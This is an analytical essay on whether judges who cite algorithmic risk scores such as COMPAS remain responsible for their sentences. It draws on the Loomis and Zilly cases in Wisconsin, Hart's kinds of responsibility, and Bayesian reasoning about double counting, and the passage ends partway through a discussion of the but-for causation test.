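# Is a judge who cites an algorithmic risk score still responsible for the decision?

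## Risk scores, sentencing and the kinds of responsibility

In many criminal courts, judges deciding on bail, sentence or parole receive a risk score, which is a number or category computed from recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to reoffend or miss court. The score is advice, and the judge still makes the decision. Courts and philosophers have had to ask whether and how using such a score affects the judge's responsibility for that decision.

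Suppose a judge rules out probation and sends a defendant to prison, citing the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's poor record under earlier supervision, and a risk assessment that shows a high risk of reoffending. The defendant objects to the use of the score. The judge replies that it only confirmed what the rest of the file showed, and that the sentence would have been the same without it. A Wisconsin judge did more or less this in the case of Eric Loomis. If the reply is true, the score made no difference to the sentence, and it is a little odd that the judge mentioned it. Otherwise, the judge has denied that a formula contributed to a prison sentence when it did.

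### How a risk score works

Most of these tools are simpler than talk of artificial intelligence suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that most instruments now in use rest on old actuarial statistics. They could find only one working system that uses advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The typical tool takes a few facts, such as age, pending charges and criminal history, gives each a weight, and adds up the results:

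score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a recorded fact and each weight w is the number of points that fact carries. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, uses nine such facts. Its developers appear to have found the weights by logistic regression, which uses past cases to estimate how much each fact raises or lowers the odds of an outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

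COMPAS, the proprietary assessment in the Wisconsin cases, draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. According to FindLaw's text of *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, COMPAS scores pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism, each from one to ten. The report on Loomis listed 21 questions with their answers, including how often the police had arrested him and how often he had returned to custody while on parole. The developer keeps the weights as a trade secret, so a defendant can check the answers, but neither the defendant nor the judge can check how the formula uses them.

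A person's total means little until someone compares it with the totals of other people, the reference group. An expert witness for Loomis likened this to motor insurance, where the insurer identifies risky groups of drivers. The developer concedes in its own guide that the tool predicts the behaviour of groups, and that a high score does not pick out a particular person who will reoffend. Someone who has never committed a violent offence can therefore score high for violence if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have a record of failed supervision. Reference groups also go out of date. *The key role of base rates* (2025), a review of four instruments, starts from the fact that reoffending has fallen in many countries over recent decades. If a tool's makers set its expected rates using an earlier group that reoffended more, the tool will tend to overstate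 the risk today.

The tools also predict something narrower than the word "reoffend" suggests. Validation studies mostly count new arrests or new convictions, so they miss unreported crimes, and the count depends partly on how heavily the police patrol an area. A general estimate of what happens after release also does not show how differently two years in prison and two years on probation would affect this defendant, which is closer to what the judge needs to know.

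Researchers usually report a risk tool's accuracy as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review with a range of 0.64 to 0.73. Matthias Burghart gives a pooled figure of 0.67 for tools that police officers use, and adds that studies led by a tool's developers reported notably better performance than independent ones. With an AUC of 0.70, the tool gives the higher score to the person who did not reoffend in about three of every ten pairs, so its scores are useful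 but far from a reliable prediction of what a defendant will do.

The AUC measures only ranking. It does not show whether a tool is calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the people to whom it assigns a 30 per cent risk go on to reoffend. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected reported any measure of calibration. Both concerned a tool called Static-99, which Fazel's team assessed by sexual reoffending where they could. In one study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. The AUC also does not determine where "high risk" begins, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Lowering it misses fewer dangerous people but labels more harmless people dangerous, so the choice is a moral one that statistics cannot settle. A judge who repeats the label "high risk" adopts that choice, usually without knowing who made it.

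*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that the tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the comparison with judges more mixed, partly because judges see things the formula doesn't include, such as signs of remorse, and partly because they also notice much that is irrelevant. A judge therefore has a decent reason to consider the score, but not to treat it as conclusive, even about risk.

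### What a sentencing judge has to decide

Risk is only one part of sentencing. In *Esteras v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the four traditional purposes of sentencing: retribution for the crime, deterrence of future crime, incapacitation to protect the public, and rehabilitation of the defendant. A risk score bears directly on protecting the public. It is somewhat relevant to rehabilitation, since it can help identify people who would benefit from treatment or closer supervision. It is irrelevant to retribution, because what people deserve depends on what they have done. A sixty-year-old first offender who kills a business partner may well score low, and a nineteen-year-old shoplifter with a string of arrests may score high, but it would be absurd to give the shoplifter the longer sentence for that reason.

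The purposes of sentencing conflict with one another, and which ones apply depends on the decision. *Esteras* concerned people who had broken the conditions of supervised release, a period of monitoring after prison. The Court held that a judge deciding whether to send such a person back to prison may not consider retribution for the original crime, though the judge who passed the original sentence had to. A judge could not get that distinction from a weighted sum of arrests and age. Even a perfectly accurate score, with an AUC of 1, would leave the judge to decide how much the risk should matter.

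Judges must also give reasons. In Wisconsin, according to the opinion on FindLaw, a judge errs by passing a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process", and must show how the parts of the sentence serve its aims. Unless the judge states the factors behind a sentence, a higher court cannot tell whether any were improper, such as the defendant's sex, and the defendant cannot know which false facts to correct. In 1977 a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that Florida had denied a man due process when a judge sentenced him to death partly on information he had no chance to deny or explain. Apart from appeals, a person the state is about to lock up also seems entitled to hear why.

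The duty covers only the reasons a judge states. This limit matters for risk scores because an appeal court can learn what influenced the judge only from the transcript.

### Hart's ship captain

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people misunderstand one another in arguments about responsibility because the word has several meanings, and he made up a story to distinguish those meanings. Karin Boxer quotes it in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. A captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone else aboard. He is rumoured to be insane, but the doctors consider him responsible for his actions. He insists that the winter storms were responsible. The courts find him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

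Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with an office. The captain had these duties before the ship left port, whether he was drunk or sober. A judge has role responsibility too, and its central duty is to decide the sentence. A tool cannot take over a duty of this kind. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI system can have tasks but not duties. They argue that it has no moral duties because it cannot choose to act differently, and no legal duties because it is not a person in any legal system.

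Causal responsibility is simply being a cause of what happened. The captain's drinking had it, and the storms may have had it as well. Porter and colleagues set the bar low: something need only be *a* cause, and may be neither the sole cause nor the most important one. On this reading a score can be causally responsible for a prison term, and so can the official who filled in the questionnaire. (How much each contributed is a further and harder matter.)

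Capacity responsibility, which the doctors were asked about, is the ability to understand one's situation, reason about it and control what one does. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, add that the person must have access to the relevant information, and that the action must not be "pre-reflective", that is, done without deliberation. Both conditions complicate the judge's case. A judge who reads a COMPAS score does not know how the formula weighs its inputs, but this is a weak excuse, since the judge knows about the gap and can put the score aside. The second condition raises a harder problem. If a high score leads the judge to impose a longer sentence without noticing its influence, the condition, taken strictly, would relieve the judge of responsibility for the part of the sentence that most needs defending. In discussing the captain, Rubel and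 colleagues argue that people who lack control at the crucial moment may still be responsible through earlier choices that brought them there. The same reasoning could apply to the judge, who chose to read the score.

On their account, moral responsibility requires role, causal and capacity responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* points out that in ordinary speech the phrase often means only a duty. In the sense that matters here, people are morally responsible for an outcome when they can properly be praised, blamed or called on to justify it. The storms caused ships to sink but are not morally responsible in this sense, and neither is a risk score.

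Answerability is the part of moral responsibility that most concerns a judge. People are answerable for a decision when others can properly ask them for the reasons behind it. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, the philosopher R. A. Duff equates responsibility with answerability and holds that one is always responsible to some person or body, for something. Duff also separates responsibility from liability. A defendant can admit to having done something and still offer a defence. Similarly, calling a judge responsible for a sentence does not accuse the judge of anything, because a judge can be fully answerable for a sentence that turns out to be beyond criticism.

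John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that Hart's account gives too much weight to blame and too little to the plain ability to explain oneself. The explanation has to consist of reasons, though they may be bad ones. People who say that a gust of wind knocked them sideways have explained an event, but only as something that happened to them. This distinction separates fairly sharply the things a judge might say about a score. "The offence was grave" is a reason. "The high number dragged my estimate up" might be truer, but it reports only a cause, and a judge who said it would be like the person knocked sideways by the wind. "The assessment shows a high risk" falls somewhere between. It is a reason if the judge can explain why belonging to a high-risk group should count in this sentence, and otherwise it is hardly more than a report of what was in the file.

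### Abdicating, sharing and keeping responsibility

A judge abdicates by remaining the official decision-maker while no longer exercising the judgement that the office requires. Agreeing with the score does not prove abdication, since a judge may think hard about each case and reach the same result as the formula. A judge who does abdicate is still answerable for the decision, but can say less to justify it. Similarly, a captain who is drunk in his cabin has stopped doing a captain's work, but must still answer for the deaths if the ship sinks. When people complain that a judge has "given up responsibility", they tend not to distinguish between exercising a duty, having it and answering for it. A judge who stops exercising the duty still has it and must answer for neglecting it.

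A judge can share responsibility for a sentence only with those whom others can properly ask to justify their part in it. These may include the developer who chose the score's weights, the officials who adopted the tool or the officer who entered the data. With so many contributors, it becomes hard to trace the outcome fairly to any one person, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The score itself can only be a cause of the sentence, so the judge cannot share moral responsibility with it.

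Sharing causation need not reduce anyone's responsibility. Rubel and colleagues imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee she knows will vote to do so, and afterwards points to the committee's decision. The committee is a cause of the change, yet the head has as much to answer for as if she had acted alone. Similarly, a judge still has to justify the whole sentence even if the developer has to justify the weights.

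A judge remains responsible by deciding on reasons that he or she has actually considered and is ready to defend. If the score was one of those reasons, defending the decision requires explaining why the score deserved any trust. The judge can remain responsible even though other people may also have to answer for their own part.

Which of these descriptions fits depends on what the judge did with the score. A judge may ignore it, even though it appears in the presentence report (the background report on a convicted person). A judge may weigh it alongside the offence and the person's record, perhaps enough to tip a close case. A judge may defer to it, treating a high score as decisive whatever else the file contains. Or a judge may reach the decision on other grounds and cite the score only as additional support.

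A judge who ignores the score is still responsible for the decision, and must also answer for disregarding any useful evidence. A judge who weighs the score also remains responsible, if they can say how much weight it had and why. Deferring to the score looks like abdication, but it seems defensible on the question of risk if the judge has studied the evidence and decided that the formula predicts better than judges do. Judges accept a pathologist's view of the cause of death in much the same way. This defence does not extend to the sentence, because the score does not measure what the offender deserves. Even on risk, Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about one case in ten.

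The judge who ruled out probation claims to have cited the score only as support. If so, the judge remains responsible for the decision, though citing the score may have needlessly made the sentence seem more scientific. However, a judge who weighed the score, or who deferred to it and then searched the file for other reasons, could have said the same words in court. The judge's later assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the score is meant to rule out those possibilities, but a judge can sincerely give that assurance and still be wrong.

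## The Loomis sentence: a score cited alongside other reasons

Eric Loomis's case is a good test of a judge's assurance that a risk score made no difference, because both the sentencing and the judge's later account of it are on record. Scott Horne, a judge in La Crosse, Wisconsin, sentenced Loomis in August 2013 and defended the sentence in January 2015. Lawyers kept arguing about whether Horne had relied on the score, and in July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court set rules for judges who want to cite one.

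### The plea and the presentence report

At about two in the morning on 11 February 2013, someone fired shots from a car in La Crosse. When the police found the car, Loomis was driving it with Michael Vang, and Loomis briefly fled. Prosecutors believed that he had also been driving when Vang fired the shots. They charged Loomis with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and two firearms offences. Loomis said that he had been at home, and that Vang had come by after the shooting to ask for a lift. His appeal lawyer added in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) that the DNA on the gun was not his and that the police found no gunpowder residue on him.

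Loomis pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but "read them in", which in Wisconsin means the judge may still consider them when sentencing the defendant for the crimes he admits. Horne said at the plea hearing that he would treat the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. The shooting was therefore the most serious matter counting against Loomis, although he denied it and no jury had tried it.

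The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which put Loomis at high risk on all three of its scales. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the corrections department warned in the same report that although scores could help identify people who needed treatment and set the conditions of their supervision, they were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or how harsh the sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the high scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence.

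### What the judge said at sentencing

*Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017), the state's later filing in the U.S. Supreme Court, reproduces much of the sentencing transcript. Horne began with Loomis's chaotic childhood and his partner's account of him as a good father. He then went through the record: a juvenile finding for theft from a vehicle, convictions for carrying a concealed weapon and for sexual assault, two revocations of supervision, and a recent conviction for supplying a prescription drug. He mentioned Loomis's patchy employment, his likely drug dependency and the company he kept. He did not believe Loomis's story about the shooting, because the police had seen Loomis in the car too soon after the shots. Horne said that the crime was extremely serious and that stray bullets could have killed bystanders.

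Horne brought up the score only after that, telling Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his history on supervision "and the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

In that sentence, Horne used the score, alongside the record, to support a claim about risk, and he gave that risk, rather than the score itself, as the reason for prison. His conclusion was a little stronger than the score, since COMPAS had put Loomis at high risk and Horne called the risk extremely high. This may have been only emphasis, but it is also what one would expect from someone who had combined the score with the record and concluded that the risk was higher than either would support alone.

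Horne sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years. The prison term was two years for fleeing and four for taking the car, one after the other. The recommendations Horne received were lower. The defence proposed a year and a half of confinement. The corrections department proposed a year and a half for fleeing and two to three years for the car, before any increase for repeat offending. The prosecution named no figure.

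Everyone who made a recommendation expected Loomis to spend some time locked up, so Horne would probably have ruled out probation even without a score. It is less clear that he would have chosen the same length of sentence. The department's recommended terms would have come to four and a half years at most, even if served one after the other. Horne chose six, citing the gravity of the crime, the ten years that the prosecution was seeking for Vang, and "the risk that you pose to the public". He did not mention the score at that point, but a few minutes earlier he had cited it as evidence of that risk.

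### What the judge said afterwards

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because of COMPAS. Horne held two hearings on the request. Rosenberg quotes him as saying at the first that Wisconsin judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with the tool. This is close to the use that the presentence report's warning had ruled out.

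At the second hearing, in January 2015, a psychologist testified for Loomis that a court could easily overestimate a defendant's risk by looking at COMPAS scores. The state called no witnesses. Horne then refused the request. He said the offence and the record had already indicated a poor chance of success on supervision, and that the score had only corroborated this. He added that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had not mentioned COMPAS.

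This does not contradict what he said in 2013, because people often give more reasons for a conclusion than they need. Someone who takes an umbrella because the sky is black and the forecast is bad may truthfully add that the black sky alone would have been enough. But Horne was giving his reasons in 2013, while in 2015 he was estimating what he would have done at a hearing that never took place, which he could not simply remember. He could be sincere and still be mistaken, as people are when they confabulate, sincerely giving reasons that did not produce their choice. He was also answering a request for resentencing, and admitting that the score had mattered would have strengthened that request.

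At the same hearing, Horne also sentenced Loomis in the separate prescription-drug case, and counted it against him that someone died after he supplied the pills. Both sides later agreed that Loomis's actions had no link to the death, and Horne amended that sentence. This is slight evidence that Horne told the truth about the score, since he was willing to change a sentence when one of his reasons for it proved wrong. It also shows that one reason in a long list can affect the result.

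### Whether the judge relied on the score

Under *State v. Travis*, a 2013 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a defendant who complains of false information at sentencing must show that it was false and that the judge actually relied on it. Judges rely on information, in this sense, if they give it explicit attention and base the sentence partly on it. Rosenberg argued that Horne had plainly done so with COMPAS, since he named it and then cited risk assessment tools in ruling out probation. *Travis* also holds that a judge's later denial of reliance does not settle the question. Rosenberg also argued that it did not help that Horne had other good reasons, because nobody could now separate them from the score.

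The state changed its position more than once on whether Horne had relied on the score. At the 2015 hearing, its lawyers said that he had not and that any reliance was harmless. In the Court of Appeals, Schimel and Remington (2015), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, defended the score as one relevant factor among many that could never justify prison by itself but that a judge did not have to ignore. Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Schimel and Remington (2016), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, agreed that Horne "did rely on COMPAS at sentencing" and argued that he was right to, because the tool was valid. After the state won there, Schimel and Tseytlin told the U.S. Supreme Court that Horne had based the sentence "entirely upon independent considerations".

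Horne had said nothing new in the meantime. Lawyers choose the position that suits the court they are in, but the ambiguity of the word "rely" also made the change easier. In the *Travis* sense, a judge relies on something by making it part of the stated basis for the decision, and it is hard to deny from the transcript that Horne did this. In another sense, a judge relies on something if the judge would have decided differently without it. Horne denied this second kind of reliance, and the transcript does not settle whether he was right. The state could consistently admit the first kind and deny the second, though it would have been more candid to say which it meant.

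By citing the score as a reason, Horne became responsible for defending it as a reason, whether or not it changed the sentence. If he also depended on it, a defence of the sentence that leaves out the score is incomplete.

### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without a dissent. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the majority that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. A judge who cites a score must also explain other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed".

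A judge may still use a score to identify low-risk people who could avoid prison, to set the terms of probation, and to assess whether supervision in the community would be safe. The last use is in tension with the first prohibition, because whether supervision would be safe is a large part of the choice between probation and prison. The court seems to allow a score to inform that choice as long as it does not determine it.

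The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to include five cautions:

- The developer has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it against Wisconsin's population.
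- The developer made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

Of these warnings, Horne had only the corrections department's own in 2013. The court did not think this mattered, because it found he had given the score "little or no weight". Researchers have since tested the warnings in an experiment.

The evidence for that finding is mixed. Horne discussed the offence and the record at length and the score only briefly, which supports it. But he included the score in the sentence ruling out probation, and people do not usually cite considerations they give no weight. The majority relied heavily on his own statement that the sentence would have been the same. It explained that the cautions exist partly to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, then excused their absence because this judge said that the score had not affected him.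 It therefore accepted the judge's own estimate of the score's influence, although the cautions were meant to guard against errors in such estimates. The majority cited *Travis* several times but did not mention its point about later denials. However, that test applies only to false or improper information, and the court had concluded that the score was neither.

At oral argument, Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The other reasons could therefore lawfully support the sentence, but they might not have led Horne to choose it, since the law also allowed a considerably shorter term.

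The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but complained in her concurrence that the majority used "consider" and "rely" as if they were interchangeable. She cited dictionary definitions, in which relying on something means depending on it or placing full confidence in it, while considering something means observing, contemplating or weighing it. She concluded that a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with everything else, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

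The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a similar distinction more fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who ought to decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, such as who promised what. Once the arbitrator has decided, the two are not supposed to weigh the decision alongside those same reasons, because then there would have been little point in going to an arbitrator. The decision replaces the reasons the arbitrator was asked to weigh. Raz called a reason of this kind pre-emptive. He thought people should normally accept someone's authority when doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than they would by judging for themselves.

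It may seem excessive to set one's own judgement aside entirely when one could just give the authority's view extra weight. Raz's reply can be put in numbers. Suppose that a judge predicts correctly for 70 defendants in every 100 and that a tool predicts correctly for 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 38 defendants. The tool will be right about 24 of these and the judge about 14. If the judge knows nothing that would help to tell the 14 from the 24, every refusal to follow the tool is a bad bet. The judge can reach the tool's 80 only by giving way each time. (These figures are invented, and real risk tools do not have such a lead.)

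Several philosophers reject this view. Donald Regan and Heidi Hurd argued, in different ways, that the word of someone who knows better is evidence of what one has reason to do. It may be very strong evidence, but it should be weighed with everything else. Linda Zagzebski has extended Raz's view from actions to beliefs, so that an expert's opinion replaces a layperson's own reasons for believing something. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an expert has said something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers whose opinions one weighs.

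The critics have a strong case when the person taking advice knows something the adviser does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts quite reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a judge may know that a defendant with a long record of burglary has since become paralysed. Raz can accept much of this, because he holds that an authority replaces only the reasons it was supposed to take into account, and the formula never took account of the broken leg. He and the critics disagree more sharply when the adviser and the person advised have the same facts but weigh them differently.

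Raz's account fits a risk score only by analogy, because a score is not an instruction. But a judge can let the score settle how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which is roughly what Roggensack means by placing full confidence in it. A judge who considers the score, in Roggensack's sense, treats it the way Lackey recommends treating experts.

Her distinction is less clear when the score tips a close case. A judge might weigh the offence, the record and the score, find the case finely balanced, and choose prison because of the score. This judge has weighed the score with everything else, which Roggensack permits, but the sentence also depended on the score, which is reliance by her dictionary definition. She cannot have meant to forbid every such case, because a judge is not weighing a factor that is never allowed to change the result. More plausibly, she meant that a score may tip the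 balance but that a judge may not decide on the score alone. On that reading, Horne could have admitted that the score added a year to the sentence without admitting reliance in Roggensack's sense, although he would have been admitting a breach of the majority's rule against using scores to set severity.

### Counting the same record twice

Raz noticed that an arbitrator's decision already takes the parties' reasons into account, so anyone who weighs the decision together with those reasons counts them twice. A judge can make the same mistake by weighing a risk score together with factors the score already reflects, and Horne's word "corroborative" is a reason to check whether he did.

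Corroboration normally comes from a source with its own access to the facts. A second person's account of a robbery supports the first if that person also saw the robbery, but it adds nothing if they only read the first person's statement. Wittgenstein gave the example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

COMPAS had little independent information about Loomis. According to the developer's guide, as cited in the opinion on FindLaw, the risk scores rest largely on criminal history, with limited use of things that can change, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. Loomis's answers recorded twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Horne's own evidence of risk, Loomis's "history" and his "history on supervision", consisted largely of the same facts.

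The two sides disagreed about what else went into the scores. Loomis's expert thought that the scales for general and violent reoffending used only criminal history, current age and age at first offence. Schimel and Remington replied that the general scale also drew on criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency, and the violence scale on problems at school and work. The longer list hardly makes the score more independent of Horne's reasoning, because he had already spoken about Vang, the drugs, the juvenile theft, the sporadic jobs and the ninth-grade education.

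A small calculation shows why the overlap matters. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people who come before a court will reoffend, so that the judge starts from a risk of 30%. Suppose also that a record like Loomis's is four times as common among those who reoffend: 40% of them have one, against 10% of the others. That makes 120 future reoffenders with such a record and 70 other people with one. Of these 190 people, 120 will reoffend, which is 63%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which works with odds:

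odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people who reoffend than among people who do not. Here the starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of 63%.

The judge then sees a high risk score. If the tool calculated the score from this record alone, all 190 people have the same high score, including the 70 who will not reoffend. The score cannot distinguish the two groups, so its likelihood ratio, once the judge knows the record, is 1. The risk is still 63%. But a judge who treats the score as new evidence, as strong as the record, will multiply the odds by 4 again, which raises them to 6.86 and the risk to 87%. In a group of 100 such defendants, this judge would expect 24 more people to reoffend than actually will,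 because the judge counted their records twice.

Judges do not multiply odds in court, and nobody can show that Horne made this mistake. If the sentence would have been the same without the score, any such mistake did not affect Loomis, but the score Horne described as corroboration then gave his conclusion little or no support. If the score did influence him, it probably did so largely by repeating what he already knew, which would also make it weak corroboration.

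Horne may have used COMPAS more innocently, as a check that he had not exaggerated the significance of Loomis's record. This is a sensible use of a score, like having a second accountant add up the same column of figures. If the score agrees with the judge's original estimate of risk, the judge can be more confident in that estimate but has no reason to raise it from "high" to "extremely high".

The Wisconsin court seems to have used "independently" to describe factors that would be enough to support a sentence without the score. A criminal record can pass that test even though the score was calculated from it, because the record would still be there if the score were removed. But the record and the score should not be counted as two separate indications of risk, and an appeal court that sees both in a transcript may overestimate how much evidence the judge had.

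The seriousness of the crime was a reason more independent of the score, because COMPAS did not measure how gravely Horne regarded the shooting. But most of that seriousness came from the shooting, which Loomis denied taking part in. Horne acknowledged that the police chase was short and did not seem to have seriously endangered anyone. His claim that the sentence would have been the same therefore rested on a record that the score largely repeated and on a disputed finding about who was in the car.

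### What a score can add

A score adds something if it contains information that the judge does not already have. Suppose that the tool also uses answers from an interview that the judge never sees. Among the 190 people with the same record, 72 of the 120 future reoffenders now receive a high score, along with 28 of the other 70. A high score then means a risk of 72 in 100, up from 63%. A lower score means that 48 of the remaining 90 will reoffend, or 53%. In the notation of probability, where R means that the person reoffends, H is the record and S is the score:

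odds(R given H and S) = odds(R given H) × P(S given H and R) / P(S given H and not R)

The last fraction measures only what the score adds once the record is known. In this example, it is 1.5 for a high score. A judge who treated the score as separate evidence would use 4 instead.

COMPAS probably doesn't add much in this way. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who wrote a second concurrence, cited a study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted as well as the whole tool. A judge could find all four in an ordinary file. She also cited more favourable research, including a study by the tool's developer.

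A score can also be useful when it contains no new facts, because its makers may know better than the judge how much the known facts matter. The likelihood ratio of 4 was a guess, and judges have few chances to learn whether their guesses are accurate. If a well-tested tool shows that people with this record reoffend half the time, the judge should lower the estimate from 63% towards 50%. The judge should not count the tool's result as further evidence of danger, because it is a different estimate from the same evidence.

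Roggensack's rule can therefore make double counting more likely. When a score reflects only what the judge already knows, a judge who weighs it "along with other relevant factors," as the rule permits, risks counting the same facts twice. A judge who lets the score replace their own estimate of risk, which the rule forbids, avoids this. That is a reason to defer to a good tool on risk, but not on the sentence, which also depends on what the defendant deserves.

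Horne could not do either of these things well. Rosenberg pointed out that COMPAS did not give a figure for how many people in Loomis's category would reoffend, so Horne had no percentage to put in place of his own. Because the weights were secret, he also could not work out how much of the score merely repeated the record. He had a set of bars at the high end of a chart. *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes the expert's testimony that bar charts of this kind can easily sway a court and make it lose sight of what is particular to the defendant.

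Abrahamson thought that a judge who considers a risk tool should set out on the record "a meaningful process of reasoning" about its relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She accepted that trial judges are busy, but considered this part of their ordinary duty to explain a sentence. She also acknowledged that it could be hard. At oral argument, the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The developer had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over the objection of Abrahamson, who wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get."

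The majority did not adopt Abrahamson's requirement. It asks judges to explain their other reasons, so a judge can comply without saying what the score contributed. Under a rule like hers, Horne would have had to say in August 2013 why the score was relevant to this defendant, and the natural next question would have been which of the facts behind the score he had not already counted. If he had said none, Loomis's lawyer could have asked, before he passed sentence, why he was mentioning the score.

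## The Zilly sentence: how much a score contributes to a decision

Six months before Horne sentenced Loomis, another Wisconsin judge, James Babler of Barron County, cited a COMPAS score when he sentenced Paul Zilly. Unlike Horne, Babler later said that the score had made a difference to the sentence, and he said by how much. Comparing the two cases helps to show what it means for a score to contribute to a decision, and whether a judge is less responsible when it does.

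### Six months for a score

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, describes Zilly's case. He had long struggled with methamphetamine. In 2012 he was trying to recover with a pastor's help when he relapsed and stole a push lawnmower and some tools, which he meant to sell for parts. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal.

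COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for reoffending in general. At the sentencing hearing in February 2013, where Zilly first heard of his score, Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be". He overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS with a colleague, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, although he had gradually softened on whether courts could use it. He disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. He said it was likely that without COMPAS "I would have given one year, six months".

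By Babler's own account, the score had added six months, a quarter of the original term. The sentence he first imposed was a year longer than the prosecutor's recommendation, and he attributed only half of that year to COMPAS, so he would have gone beyond the deal even without the score. ProPublica makes the effect sound larger. It quotes a lawyer for the state, who told the Wisconsin Supreme Court in the Loomis case that nobody wanted judges to impose the maximum just because a defendant scored ten. Babler's figures do not support ProPublica's comment that this is almost exactly what happened to Zilly.

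Six months is still a long time to spend in prison because of a score, and this score was a weak reason for it. Zilly could rate higher for violence than for crime in general, even though every violent crime is a crime, because each label compares a person with other people on the same scale, and violent reoffending is much rarer. ProPublica followed up more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Of those whom COMPAS had marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years, but only 20% of those marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. The developer disputes the analysis. If Babler took "high risk" to mean that Zilly would probably attack someone, he misread it.

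Like Horne, Babler was only estimating what he would have done, and he may have been wrong. Suppose for now that both judges' estimates were right.

### The but-for test

Lawyers commonly test for causation by asking whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. If it would not have, the supposed cause is a difference-maker. Zilly's score was a difference-maker for the length of his sentence, because without it Babler would have given him 18 months instead of two years, but he would have gone to prison anyway. Anyone who asks whether the score caused the sentence therefore has to say whether they mean its length or the imprisonment itself.

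Loomis's score fails the but-for test on any description, if Horne was right that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. That does not establish that the score caused no part of the sentence, because the test has a well-known fault. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, illustrate it with a siege in London, in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a shotgun at them. The post-mortem found that his wounds to the brain, heart and liver could each have killed him. He would still have died if any one of these shots had missed, so by the but-for test none of the marksmen caused his death, which is absurd.

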